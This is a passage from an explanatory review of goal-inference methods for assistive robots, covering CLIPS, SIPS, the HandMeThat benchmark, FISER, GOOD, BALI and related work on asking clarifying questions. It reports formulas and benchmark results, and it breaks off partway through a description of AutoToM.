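Faster computers would help with long lists, but somebody would still have to write the description of the world that CLIPS starts from, with a PDDL rule for every action. The rule for unlocking a door, for example, has to specify that the player needs a key of the right colour and that the key disappears afterwards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also chose the salient actions and wrote the examples in the language model's prompt.

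A gap in this description can do more harm than a wrong number. If a principal asks the robot to wipe the table but nobody has written a rule for wiping, no plan can contain that action, so the request is very improbable under every goal. Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the listed goals, and the goal that produces commands closest to the request gets the largest share. The robot could then be confident about a goal when it should have concluded that its list was missing something.

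Some hand-written parts look easier to replace than others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest learning which actions are salient, either from a collection of real requests or by working out which actions distinguish one goal from another. People are more likely to mention fetching the only blue key than walking three steps to the left, because a listener learns more from it. The rules of the world are harder to replace, and researchers have begun using language models to write them.

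In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of inverse planning in general, arguing that it needs hand-specified rules and likelihoods that rarely hold outside controlled settings. They instead trained a neural network that uses only pedestrians' paths to infer where they are going, what they like and which places they believe are open.

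The network learned from simulated pedestrians whose beliefs and preferences the researchers knew, and recordings of real people don't come with such labels. It also chooses among only 24 fixed destinations. Doering and colleagues used a Bayesian inverse planner as an approximate upper limit on performance in their simulation, because the simulated pedestrians took nearly the shortest route, as the planner assumes. Inverse planning is very hard to beat when its assumptions are true, so a learned model becomes attractive when they are false. But in those cases nobody can check the model's answers against known beliefs.

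### What the assistant can see and ask

CLIPS always has the location of every object, and it assumes that the principal knows these locations too. Neither is true in an ordinary kitchen. If someone opens an empty cupboard while looking for glasses, CLIPS treats the action as wasted and may infer that the person plans poorly. An observer who allowed for mistaken beliefs could take the same action as evidence that the person wants something usually kept in that cupboard.

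Researchers have made progress in relaxing both assumptions, mostly outside CLIPS. The 2020 method for inferring goals from actions can allow for some chance that each observed fact is wrong, but this doesn't help when the description omits an object. Zhi-Xuan reported in 2024 that a later extension infers a person's goals and beliefs together. The plan for CLIPS itself was to add a system that builds a three-dimensional model of a scene from camera images.

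The assistant's inability to ask questions also matters more as the number of goals grows. A vague request about gems might leave two possibilities, but one in a real kitchen might leave 50 possible meals, and a single question could rule out most of them. CLIPS would need belief-space planning to calculate the value of asking. This planning has to consider what each answer would reveal about all of those goals, so it takes more computation with more goals.

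### Access to token probabilities

CLIPS also depends on token probabilities, which AI companies have been withdrawing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down two models used in the gem puzzle on 4 January 2024: Curie, which scored requests, and text-davinci-002, the tuned model in the literal readers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that nobody can now reproduce their results exactly, but they expected similar ones from davinci-002, the replacement base model they used for the household problems.

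OpenAI set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for davinci-002. By November, it no longer listed the model as awaiting shutdown. OpenAI recommended GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5 mini as replacements, but both are tuned models, so they may have the overconfidence that led the researchers to choose base models.

Some of OpenAI's 2026 models still return log-probabilities, the logarithms of token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only with the model's reasoning turned off. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

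Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but the Gemini 3 models also no longer return them, according to a reply on its developer forum. A user, J_Kvt, had asked why the feature had stopped working and was told that the change was intended (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*).

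Even where the feature exists, it doesn't quite do what CLIPS needs, which is to score the words a person chose. Dong describes it as giving the probability of each token the model chose for its own answer, along with the top alternatives. A program could work through the person's sentence one token at a time, requesting the most likely next tokens and looking for the person's actual token among them, but an unusual word might not be on the list. The lists are also short, and requests for them can fail. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported that GPT-5.4 with reasoning off returned 20 alternatives per token, while the same request to GPT-5.4 mini failed with a server error.

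Researchers can avoid all this by running a model with downloadable weights on their own computers, where they can score any sentence. Hugging Face, which hosts such models, offers software called TGI for running them. *Add scores output from TGI* explains that the software returns log-probabilities for tokens, which can be added to get the log-probability of the whole sequence. Curie had only 6.7 billion parameters, so a replacement wouldn't have to be large. The shutdowns prevent an exact repeat of the original tests, but they aren't what limits the method to small worlds.

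### Sampling instead of listing everything

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues handle the long lists by considering a sample of the possibilities. Their 2020 method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), already did this for actions. It keeps a collection of hypotheses, or particles, each combining a goal with part of a plan for reaching it. The program draws the goals from the prior and makes a short plan for each. When the person acts, the program gives more weight to the particles that predicted the action. Once a few particles have most of the weight, the program copies them and drops unlikely ones.

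SIPS reduces computation mainly by keeping plans short. It assumes that people don't plan all the way to their goal, so it doesn't compute full plans. Each search stops after a random number of situations, about 38 on average with the settings in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' 2020 tests. The program plans further only when a particle's plan runs out or the person ends up in a situation the plan doesn't cover.

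If the program drops the true goal too early, it can recover that goal later. It sometimes replaces a particle's goal with one that now looks close to what the person has achieved. It can also go back to the point where a particle's plan diverged from the person's behaviour and replan from there.

In 2020, the researchers compared SIPS with a method that calculates in advance what a person with each goal would do in every situation. They capped this calculation at 250,000 steps. The table shows each method's average computing time per action, including preparation, and the probability it assigned to the true goal after three-quarters of the person's actions.

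| | Goals | Possible situations | Seconds, SIPS | Seconds, calculating in advance | True goal, SIPS | True goal, calculating in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 2.55 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | about 10^5 | 0.86 | 154 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | about 10^5 | 4.15 | 63.6 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | about 10^30 | 28.0 | 1,069 | 0.87 | 0.05 |

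In the tiny taxi world, calculating everything in advance was faster and more accurate than SIPS. In the other three worlds, the calculation reached its step limit and did no better than guessing. SIPS handled the enormous number of situations in the server problem, and this example alone shows that inverse planning from actions can work outside a gridworld. But 28 seconds per action would be far too slow for a robot helping in a kitchen.

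SIPS has since become much faster. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan reported that it ran at 10 to 75 actions per second on one processor, and in the 2025 thesis described it as faster than real time and able to handle hundreds of possible goals.

The method needs more than random sampling to handle many goals. The 2020 tests used 10 particles per goal, so the 20 server attacks needed 200 particles, more than if each goal had simply been listed once. Using fewer particles risks leaving out the true goal. With 800 equally likely goals, 100 random draws would miss the true one 88% of the time. The version for large numbers of goals therefore learns to suggest likely goals from what the person has already achieved, then checks each suggestion against the person's actions. Zhi-Xuan reports that this version matched exact Bayesian inference with as many as 800 goals and took as little as 0.08 seconds per action.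 Other researchers use language models to suggest the goals.

The same approach could shorten the list of commands. A language model would read the request and suggest N commands that it might express, and the program would estimate the likelihood of the words as

P(u | π) ≈ (1/N) · Σ P(u | c) · P(c | π) / q(c)

where q(c) is the probability that the language model suggests command c. Dividing by q(c) keeps a command from counting more just because the model suggests it often. With good suggestions, a few dozen commands might replace the 251,175. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose using language models in this way but didn't try it in CLIPS. They listed all the goals and commands in their tests because the numbers were manageable and sampling would have added random variation to the results.

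The figures for hundreds of goals come from SIPS, which learns from actions alone. Published tests of CLIPS, which also uses words, stop at 12 goals, and in 2024 Zhi-Xuan still listed larger sets of goals, instructions and environments as future work. Sampling also doesn't replace the hand-written rules or help the assistant see the room or ask a question. In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues named chance events and continuous actions, such as a robot arm's movements, as further limits, and suggested adding planners designed to handle them.

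Short plans may also be less useful to a robot that has to help than to an observer. SIPS only has to predict the person's next few actions to recognise a goal, but the CLIPS robot has to estimate the total cost of reaching each goal, including the later parts of the plan, before it can choose its own action. In VirtualHome, low search limits made these estimates unstable. A larger version of CLIPS could therefore recognise the right goals quickly but still need long searches, or another hand-derived formula, to decide how to help.

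## Ambiguous household requests in the HandMeThat benchmark

In a home with hundreds of objects, a robot can't list every goal a person might have and make a plan for each. *HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2023) is a benchmark for interpreting vague requests in such a home. In each problem, a robot watches a simulated person work towards a hidden goal. The person then stops and asks for help, sometimes saying only "Bring me that", and the robot has to work out which object they mean and what to do with it.

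The home exists only as text. Each scene has 14 fixed locations, such as a sofa and a refrigerator, and about 230 objects from a list of 155 kinds. The robot has 15 to 30 valid actions at each step. The goals come from BEHAVIOR-100, a collection of everyday household activities that Wan and colleagues condensed into 69 templates, such as putting all of one kind of paper product into a box. Filling in the templates gives more than 300,000 goals, compared with at most 12 in the tests of CLIPS.

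### How the simulated person asks for help

A planning program finds an efficient plan for the goal, carries out part of it and stops at a random point, after 15 actions on average. The simulated person then chooses what help to ask for. The probability of choosing help m is

P(m) ∝ exp(3 · U(m) − 1.5 · c(m))

where U(m) is the average number of actions the help would save, and c(m) is roughly the number of details needed to describe it.

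The person can then leave out some of those details. Someone who wants the knife in the sink might ask for "the knife", "the one in the sink" or just "that". The program chooses the wording with the rational speech act model, in which the speaker weighs how well a listener would understand each option against its length. The speaker and listener reason about each other for ten rounds. This speaker is more careful than the one in CLIPS.

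### Four levels of ambiguity

Wan and colleagues sort the problems by what a listener needs to find the right object. At Level 1, the words are enough, as with "Bring me the apple on the table" when there is only one apple on the table.

At Level 2, the listener also needs to infer the goal. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that fits this description. A person takes a document from a cabinet, puts it into a box on the sofa and says "Please give me the dusty one." More than 30 objects in the home are dusty, but only one of them is a document.

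At Level 3, the listener must also consider why the speaker chose those words. Suppose there are books all over the room, but one book and the only coat are on the sofa. Both would help with the speaker's goal. The speaker says "Could you pass that from the sofa?" Someone who wanted the coat could have just asked for the coat, but someone who wanted that particular book had a reason to mention the sofa, so the listener should pass the book.

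The rational speech act formula measures the strength of this clue. Suppose the coat and one of three books are on the sofa, and the speaker can mention only one detail. If all four objects are equally likely beforehand and α is 2, the value used in HandMeThat, a speaker who wants the book on the sofa mentions the sofa with probability 0.69, while a speaker who wants the coat mentions it with probability 0.20. After one round of this reasoning, a listener who hears the sofa mentioned gives the book on it a probability of 0.78.

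At Level 4, the request stays ambiguous even after all this reasoning. For example, a person packing a picnic may need one more fruit when the refrigerator holds several kinds. Any of them would complete the picnic, but the person may want an apple. The benchmark includes questions a robot could ask in such cases, but none of the robots whose published scores appear below used them.

### What people and simple programs scored

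Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum gave people 25 problems from each level, with every object in the home listed, and let them choose one object per problem. They chose correctly in 92% of problems at Level 1, 80% at Level 2, 36% at Level 3 and 16% at Level 4. When people had to search the home for objects, the scores fell to 76%, 52%, 20% and 8%.

The low score at Level 3 is partly due to the benchmark's design. Its speaker assumes that the listener already knows the goal, so some requests are clear only to a listener who does. A speaker who allowed for the listener's uncertainty would have to average over all the goals the listener might infer, which the researchers found intractable. Even a listener who knows the goal can't always tell which object the person wants. If the person is collecting fruit and a drink for a picnic but has handled only fruit so far, nothing indicates whether they want milk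 or juice.

A second version of the benchmark addresses these problems. It keeps 25 of the templates, which all involve only moving objects, and uses only requests to bring something. It has 116,146 problems instead of 10,000. The simulated person now stops at points where their earlier actions help predict what they need next. People's scores rose to 100%, 80%, 40% and 30%.

A simple rule did nearly as well as people on this version, scoring 100%, 64%, 39% and 29%. It looks for objects that fit the request and picks one of the same kind as those the person has already handled. The rule has an advantage because it reads the request and the scene in the simulator's formal notation. But its success means a high score on HandMeThat is weak evidence of sophisticated goal inference.

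Neural networks that had to learn from the text did much worse. One that imitated expert solutions scored 30%, 29%, 13% and 15%. When the researchers told it which part of the goal the person needed help with, its score at Level 2 rose to 67%. Another network, which learned by trial and error, almost never succeeded because it was rewarded only for completing a whole task.

### FISER predicts the request's meaning before acting

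Telling a network the goal improved its performance, so training it to predict the goal might also help. Wan, Wu and colleagues took this approach in 2024 with a method called FISER (Follow Instructions with Social and Embodied Reasoning). It uses a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Theirs was tiny, with 4.7 million parameters, and they trained it from scratch.

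The network receives four inputs: the state of the home, the person's past actions, the request, and the robot's actions so far. It represents each object as a single unit that combines its kind, properties and location, so that a scene with hundreds of objects stays manageable. It processes the inputs in nine layers. After the sixth, it predicts the specific object the person wants, and this prediction replaces the ambiguous request. The last three layers choose the robot's actions.

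In a second design, the network also predicts, after its third layer, the relevant part of the person's plan by filling four slots, for example "all", "book", "inside" and "box". This prediction then replaces the record of the person's actions.

The researchers trained the network on problems labelled with the correct object and plan. It performed better when they trained the part that interprets the request separately from the part that acts. The table compares the percentages of problems solved in a single attempt on the second version of the benchmark.

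| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Rule that matches earlier objects | 100 | 64 | 39 | 29 |
| Transformer, actions only | 78 | 55 | 36 | 38 |
| FISER, object first | 89 | 74 | 52 | 43 |
| FISER, plan and then object | 72 | 74 | 52 | 51 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain prompt | 72 | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with goals and an example | 82 | 25 | 13 | 9 |
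| GPT-4 Turbo, object first | 80 | 36 | 18 | 17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, goal and then object | 77 | 34 | 17 | 20 |

Predicting the object before acting improved the Transformer's score at every level. Predicting the plan as well helped only at Level 4 and lowered the score at Level 1, where the robot doesn't need to know the plan. Wan and colleagues suggest that this extra task used up some of the small network's capacity.

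FISER scored higher than people at Levels 3 and 4, but this doesn't mean it understands people better. It had trained on more than 100,000 problems from the same simulator, while the human players had only an introduction to the rules. At Level 4, the available evidence isn't enough to determine what the person wants, so a high score has to come from knowing what this simulated person tends to ask for, and a real person's habits would be different.

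### Prompted language models

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo handled clear requests fairly well but did poorly when it had to infer the goal. It did better when given a list of the 25 goal types and a worked example, and when asked to name the object before planning. In the AAAI conference version of the paper by Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), 36% of the model's Level 2 failures were planning errors, such as looking for an object in the wrong place. Another 31% came from misreading the person's intention, and in 23% the robot brought something that was already where it belonged.

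Some of this gap comes from the test set-up. The Transformer chose each action from a list of valid ones, whereas GPT-4 Turbo had to write out the whole sequence and could include impossible steps. Common sense could also mislead GPT-4 Turbo, as when it chose a radish for a person who seemed to be making soup. That would be reasonable in a real kitchen but didn't match any goal in the benchmark. Some of the benchmark's goals are also odd. In the "loading the dishwasher" template, for example, the person puts the dishes in the sink. A network learns such conventions by training on the simulator, but a language model has to override its general knowledge of homes to follow them.

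Newer models have not clearly done better. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, October 2026) used FISER's style of prompt with GPT-5, a model from August 2025, and reported scores of 81%, 18%, 8% and 7%. Adding a written description and a computer-generated picture of each of the person's actions made no significant difference.

GPT-5 scored lower above Level 1 than the much older GPT-4 Turbo, but the tests differed. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues used 400 problems divided equally among the 25 goal templates, whereas many problems in the benchmark's own Level 2 have simple goals. They also counted a problem as solved only if the model identified the exact target object. They didn't run the trained Transformer on the same sample, so it's unclear how much its lead would shrink. OpenAI has since released stronger models, and these scores don't show how well they would do.

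### Learning the answer instead of computing it

FISER learns to predict the answer directly from the evidence, whereas CLIPS calculates a likelihood for each goal. The two approaches are related because of how the simulator creates its problems. It picks a goal and then generates actions and a request from it, so the problems are samples from a prior and a likelihood. A large enough network, trained to predict the requested object on enough of these samples, would approach the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for the simulated person.

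FISER can handle scenes with 230 objects because it doesn't need a separate plan for each goal or a score for each possible command. But people still have to describe the world by hand. Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum wrote the simulator's rules in PDDL, along with its goal templates and model of speech. FISER uses their work only during training, which took about a week on one graphics processor, and not each time someone makes a request.

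*Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration Through Logic-Guided Reasoning* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that stayed closer to explicit inference. It learned weighted logical rules connecting a person's behaviour to their goal, and updated the robot's beliefs about the person with Bayes' rule after each action. On the first version of the benchmark, this method scored 28%, 25%, 21% and 22% on Levels 1 to 4. FISER scored 90%, 63%, 28% and 41% on a subset of that version limited to goals like those in its training. Level 1 requests are unambiguous, so the earlier method's 28% there suggests a problem with something other than inferring the goal, and its low scores are not good evidence against Bayesian inference. Wan and colleagues didn't test CLIPS on the benchmark.

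FISER's robot also makes less use of uncertainty than the one in CLIPS. Its network computes a probability for each object but passes only its best guess to the part that plans the actions. If the network gives the book a probability of 0.55 and the coat 0.45, the robot acts as if the book were certain. The CLIPS robot can take more than one possible goal into account, as it did when it unlocked a door that led to both of the likely gems. The researchers measured how often FISER's predictions were right, but not whether its probabilities were well calibrated, and HandMeThat doesn't reward a robot for allowing for several possibilities.

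If the robot fetches the wrong object, a reader can check the predicted plan to see whether the robot had inferred, for example, that the person was putting books into a box. But the plan doesn't show which actions led to that inference or how close the alternatives were. In CLIPS, a researcher can look up the likelihood of each action and utterance under every goal and find the one that made the inferred goal more probable than the others.

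It's also unclear how well FISER would work outside its training conditions. A Bayesian planner can evaluate a new goal as soon as someone adds it to its list of possible goals, but FISER's published tests use only goal templates from its training. Even between versions of the benchmark, its Level 3 score fell from 52% on the second to 28% on the first, while people scored 40% and 36%. The comparison is rough because people faced all 69 templates in the first version.

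Using real requests would be a bigger change. HandMeThat builds its sentences from fixed patterns and a 250-word vocabulary. Its simulated person also asks for things that a real person would pick up themselves. In the episode with the dusty document, the person is standing at the sofa where the document lies. A helper in the cooking experiment would have inferred from such a request that the speaker meant something out of reach. *HEIR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides recordings of 17 people making 1,836 requests to a robot in their own words, which could be used for a more realistic test.

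## Inferring unlisted goals in cooking and building tasks

All the goals in HandMeThat come from templates its designers wrote, but a real cook may want a dish that nobody has put on a list. An observer then has to come up with possible goals as well as estimate how probable each one is. Recent systems use a language model to propose the goals, and some also use it to do much of the estimating.

### Goals proposed from a conversation

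Ma, Qu and colleagues first presented GOOD, a method that infers goals from conversation alone, at a 2024 workshop and describe it in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025). A program chats with someone about a task, such as buying ingredients for a cake, while a language model keeps a list of possible goals in plain English. For each goal, the program prompts a language model to role-play a person with that goal and looks up the probability it gives to the user's actual words. This probability is the likelihood P(u | g), which the program uses in Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal.

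The list may not contain the true goal, so the program adds an "unspecified" hypothesis, that the person has no particular goal. Suppose the list contains only cocoa and noodles, and the user says "I'd like something refreshing." With invented numbers, the probability of that sentence might be 0.0001 if the user wants cocoa, 0.00002 if they want noodles and 0.001 if they have no particular goal. If the program compared only the two listed goals, it would give cocoa 83%. With the extra hypothesis, cocoa gets 9% and "unspecified" gets 89%, so the program prompts the language model to propose new goals. CLIPS has no such check for an incomplete list.

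In tests with simulated users, human raters scored GOOD's shopping carts and household actions higher than those of a version that prompted a language model to pick the most likely goal. But GOOD's scores were not significantly higher than those of a version that tracked no goals and just gave the model the conversation so far.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes a later version that no longer needs token probabilities. A language model compares candidate goals two at a time and judges which is likelier given the conversation, and the program ranks the goals by how often they win. These win rates are not posteriors. If goal A beats B and C, and B beats C, the win rates are 100%, 50% and 0%, whether A is slightly more likely than B or a hundred times more likely.

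Ma and colleagues used 30 multiple-choice questions to test ranking goals separately from generating them, with the answer choices as candidate goals. When the right answer was among the candidates, pairwise comparison picked it every time, while asking a model directly for the most likely goal succeeded about 60% of the time. Better ranking can't help much when the true goal isn't among the candidates. When a language model had to generate them, pairwise comparison fell to 33%, about the same as the other methods.

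### How BALI uses actions as well

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, also use the person's actions to infer the goal. In their method, BALI, a person and a robot take turns doing the steps of a recipe. In their example, someone says "I want a quick Italian dinner" and boils water. The robot considers pasta and rice, judges pasta more likely and fetches some. After the person adds it to the pot, several pasta dishes are still possible, so the robot asks whether they want red or white sauce.

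At each step, a language model condenses what the person has said and done into one sentence. It then proposes dishes that fit, drops those that no longer do, and scores the rest. To choose the robot's next action, the program looks a few steps ahead. A language model filters out unsuitable actions, and each remaining action a gets a total score:

S(a) = Σ w_g · F_g(a) + Σ w_l · F_l(a)

F_g(a) is a language model's rating of how relevant action a is to dish g, and F_l(a) is its rating for a stated preference l, such as "healthy". The weights w set how much each rating counts. The program adds up the scores along each possible sequence of actions, and the robot takes the first step of the best sequence.

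Fetching a bowl helps with many dishes and is rated well for all of them, so it is a good choice while the robot is unsure which dish is wanted. But the ratings can't be negative. If the dish could be pasta or salad, blending the only tomato gets a high rating for pasta and at worst zero for salad, the same as an action that has nothing to do with salad. CLIPS would penalize blending the tomato for making the salad impossible.

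Very little of BALI's method is Bayesian. A language model supplies the candidate dishes, their probabilities and the action ratings. Unlike CLIPS, BALI has no separate likelihoods for words and actions that a researcher could inspect. It uses Bayes' rule only when choosing a question, and even then the likelihoods are a language model's ratings.

### When to ask, and what

CLIPS can't ask questions, and its planning rule would give the answers no value anyway. BALI decides whether to ask by measuring the robot's uncertainty as entropy:

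H(g) = −Σ p(g) · log p(g)

Entropy is zero when one dish is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when n dishes are equally likely. The robot asks a question if

H(g) > C(t) · log n

where C(t) is the cost of interrupting. This cost is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum. Dividing both sides by log n gives a simpler reading: the robot asks when its uncertainty, as a share of the maximum, is greater than C(t).

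To choose a question, the program works out how each possible answer would change the probabilities. Ghose and colleagues give the example of asking whether the dish should be warm or chilled. The numbers below are invented.

| | Fruit oatmeal | Fruit parfait | Fruit smoothie | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 1.52 |
| Probability of answering "warm" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |
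| After "warm" | 0.857 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.72 |
| After "chilled" | 0.069 | 0.621 | 0.310 | 1.22 |

BALI treats the two answers as equally likely, which gives an expected entropy of 0.97 bits after the question and a value of 0.55 bits for asking it. But the numbers in the table give "chilled" a probability of 58%, which lowers the value to 0.51 bits. Asking whether the dish should contain fruit would have a value of zero, because all three dishes do.

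Before the question, the entropy is 96% of its maximum of 1.58 bits. Suppose C(t) starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 per step to a minimum of 0.4. The robot can ask one step after its previous question. The answer "chilled" lowers the entropy to 77% of the maximum, and the robot could ask again after three steps. The answer "warm" lowers it to 46%, and the robot would have to wait six steps. Both waits assume that nothing else changes the probabilities.

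Ghose and colleagues describe the rule as asking only when the expected information outweighs the penalty for interrupting. But the rule compares the penalty with the robot's total uncertainty, not with the amount a question would remove. A very uncertain robot could therefore ask a question that hardly reduces its uncertainty. The rule also doesn't account for whether the answer would change what the robot does next. If all three dishes need berries, for example, the robot could fetch the berries before asking.

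### What the cooking tests found

In the simulation, a person cooks one of 30 recipes, which take 23 steps on average, and never makes a mistake. The robot isn't given the list. Ghose and colleagues paired preferences such as "sweet" and "breakfast" and chose a recipe that fit both, which gave 967 runs. They counted each unnecessary step as a mistake by the robot. Top-1 accuracy is how often the robot's first guess was the right dish, and top-3 accuracy is how often the dish was among its three best guesses.

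| | Mistakes per run | Top-1 accuracy | Top-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 11.75 | 49.8% | 87.3% |
| Dialogue only (GOOD) | 13.44 | 56.7% | 89.8% |
| BALI, no questions | 4.90 | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.10 | 75.2% | 98.8% |
| BALI with questions, large model | 3.12 | 78.9% | 98.9% |

Without questions, BALI was barely better than GOOD at naming the dish, but it made about a third as many mistakes. Its robot could often help without knowing the exact recipe, because the right dish was nearly always among its top three guesses and it favoured actions that suited several dishes. When it could ask questions, the robot asked about two per run, which greatly improved its first guesses but prevented only one or two mistakes.

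The lower number of mistakes isn't clear evidence that combining words and actions helps, because the methods also differ in how they plan. GOOD chooses an action based on its most likely goal, without looking ahead. The actions-only robot looks ahead, but it chooses actions by how predictable they are under a language model. A fairer test would run BALI with the person's words removed and everything else unchanged.

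Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Ghose and colleagues report that when the robot could ask questions, it made its last wrong guess 6% to 7% of the way through a run on average. If all its later guesses were right, its top-1 accuracy should have been above 90%, but the reported figure is 75% to 79%.

Knowing the possible recipes made the task much easier. Given the list of 30, BALI made 1.92 mistakes without questions. Given thousands of sample action sequences for each recipe as well, it made 0.12 mistakes without questions and none with them. An actions-only method with the same list and samples made 2.12 mistakes.

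The researchers also tried BALI on a real robot arm in three trials, with participants from their research group who hadn't worked on the project. One asked for "something quick" and began a smoothie, but the robot started blending before the participant had fetched all the ingredients. Another asked for "something healthy" and gathered vegetables. The robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl. When they chose the bowl, it helped make a salad, though it mistakenly poured in oil.

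The robot didn't recognise actions from video, so participants had to tell it aloud what they were doing. The program took 12 to 14 seconds per step, even though it used the small model and looked only two steps ahead. In a 23-step recipe with the robot taking every other step, the person would spend about two and a half minutes waiting for it to decide.

### Other ways to resolve uncertainty

A robot can also be unsure what the person just did. *Improved Inference of Human Intent by Combining Plan Recognition and Language Feedback* (Idrees, Yun and colleagues, 2023) studies a robot that uses unreliable sensors to follow someone's progress through listed tasks, such as washing hands or making tea. The robot can ask whether the person has just done a particular action, and it uses the yes-or-no answer to update its beliefs about the action and, through that, the goal.

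The robot treats the decision to ask as part of a POMDP. It earns 5 points for asking about the right action when the person is making a mistake, loses 5 for any other question, and gets nothing for waiting. If it looked only one step ahead, it should ask when it is more than 50% sure that a question will earn the points, but the actual planner looks further ahead.

In 880 simulated trials, questions improved the results only slightly. With the least reliable sensors, accuracy about the goal rose by 1%, and accuracy about the person's next action rose by 4% in the kitchen and 2% in a block-stacking task. A version that asked the right question at every step did better still, by 3% on goals and 7% on actions, but the robot asked 68% fewer questions than that version. When people switched between tasks and the sensors were poor, asking made the results slightly worse because the robot often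 asked about the wrong action.

The model also assumes that 99% of answers are correct. If the robot is 60% sure that someone has turned off the tap, a "yes" raises this to 99%. If answers were right 90% of the time, a "yes" would raise it only to 93%. Idrees and colleagues designed the robot partly for people with dementia, whose answers may be less reliable, but had not yet tested it with them.

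Some questions are also harder to answer than others. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (*Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, 2026) argue that choosing questions only for the information they provide can lead to wrong or uncertain answers. Their robot has to identify one of several similar objects. It chooses questions based on both how informative they are and how easily a person can answer them, and asks about visible features such as colour or shape.

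The robot may not need to ask if it can create a situation where the person's next action reveals the goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, by several of the BALI researchers, gives the example of a person who could be making salad or stew. The robot fetches the remaining ingredients instead of adding any to the bowl or pan, so the person has to choose where the kale goes. In simulations, this approach led to 0.7 extra steps per meal, compared with 7 for a robot that simply sought the most information. But this robot had a list of 30 recipes and many examples of how people might cook each one.

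### Using Bayes' rule with proposed goals

A language model can propose the goals without also judging the evidence. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, do this for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The language model repeatedly suggests goals, such as opening the oven, and the number of times it suggests each one sets the prior. The likelihood comes from the joystick:

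P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β · (sim(a, a_g) + 1))

Here a_g is the movement that would help with goal g, and sim measures how closely the person's movement matches it in direction, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. If the person's movement goes against every proposed goal, the robot stops helping, and the language model takes this conflict into account when it proposes new goals. This serves the same purpose as GOOD's "unspecified" goal.

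The program stops collecting suggestions once 5% or fewer of them are goals that have come up only once, and it usually drops those goals. This keeps the list short but makes the robot less likely to help with unusual goals. Eleven of the 12 people who tried the system preferred it to the three alternatives, which included steering without help. It took about as long as unaided steering but required less joystick work. The system doesn't use speech, so the results show only that Bayes' rule can work with unlisted goals when the evidence comes from actions.

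### A partner's hidden building target

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, August 2026) tests a robot that updates its beliefs from both actions and talk. In a task based on the board game La Boca, a person and the robot build a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and the structure has to match both pictures.

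For each picture the person might have, a language model predicts what they would do and then rates how well their actual behaviour fits. This rating replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule. The method is inverse planning with a language model in place of the planner, which avoids computing the best plan for every picture. The robot also takes into account any discussion with the person about where to put pieces. An ordinary program checks that each move is physically possible.

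The robot chose from a list of four pictures, one of which nobody was using, so it had to infer the target but did not have to come up with the candidates itself. The average probability it gave the correct picture started at 25% and rose with each of two updates.

Five graduate students each built with three versions of the robot. They needed 5.2 steps on average with the full system, and 6.4 when the robot could still talk and plan but didn't estimate the person's picture. With the third version, trained by trial and error, they averaged 10.2 steps, but four of the five gave up in frustration. Average trust scores for the three versions, in that order, were 84.9, 81.1 and 57.1, compared with 68.6 before the experiment.

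The difference of 1.2 steps is the best evidence that inferring the partner's picture helped, but it comes from only five people. The study also didn't test how much of the inference came from actions and how much from talk. The students may have done much of the coordinating themselves. They finished every structure with either language-model robot, whereas two language-model players paired in simulation finished only 6 out of 10 within the 15-step limit. The robot could ask for clarification during a conversation, but Mangalindan and colleagues left it to future work to make these questions depend on how unsure the robot is.

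## Language models that build or replace the model of the person

BALI gets its candidate dishes from a language model, but its designers decided in advance that the robot should infer a dish. In other situations, an observer must also consider what a person has seen or believes. Some newer methods use a language model to select which of these to consider, or to write the planning rules that an expert must write for CLIPS. Others train a language model to do the whole inference. Many of the tests come from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want, know and believe.

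### AutoToM chooses what to infer

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model at every step of a Bayesian inference. Given a story and a question, the model first lists the events in order, including what people did and said. It picks the few mental variables that seem necessary to answer the question, such as a goal or a belief, and generates possible values for each. It then estimates the probabilities that connect them, for example how likely someone with a certain goal and belief would be to act as they did. AutoToM combines these estimates using Bayes' rule.

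To decide whether it has considered enough, AutoToM calculates a score:

U = −H − α · n

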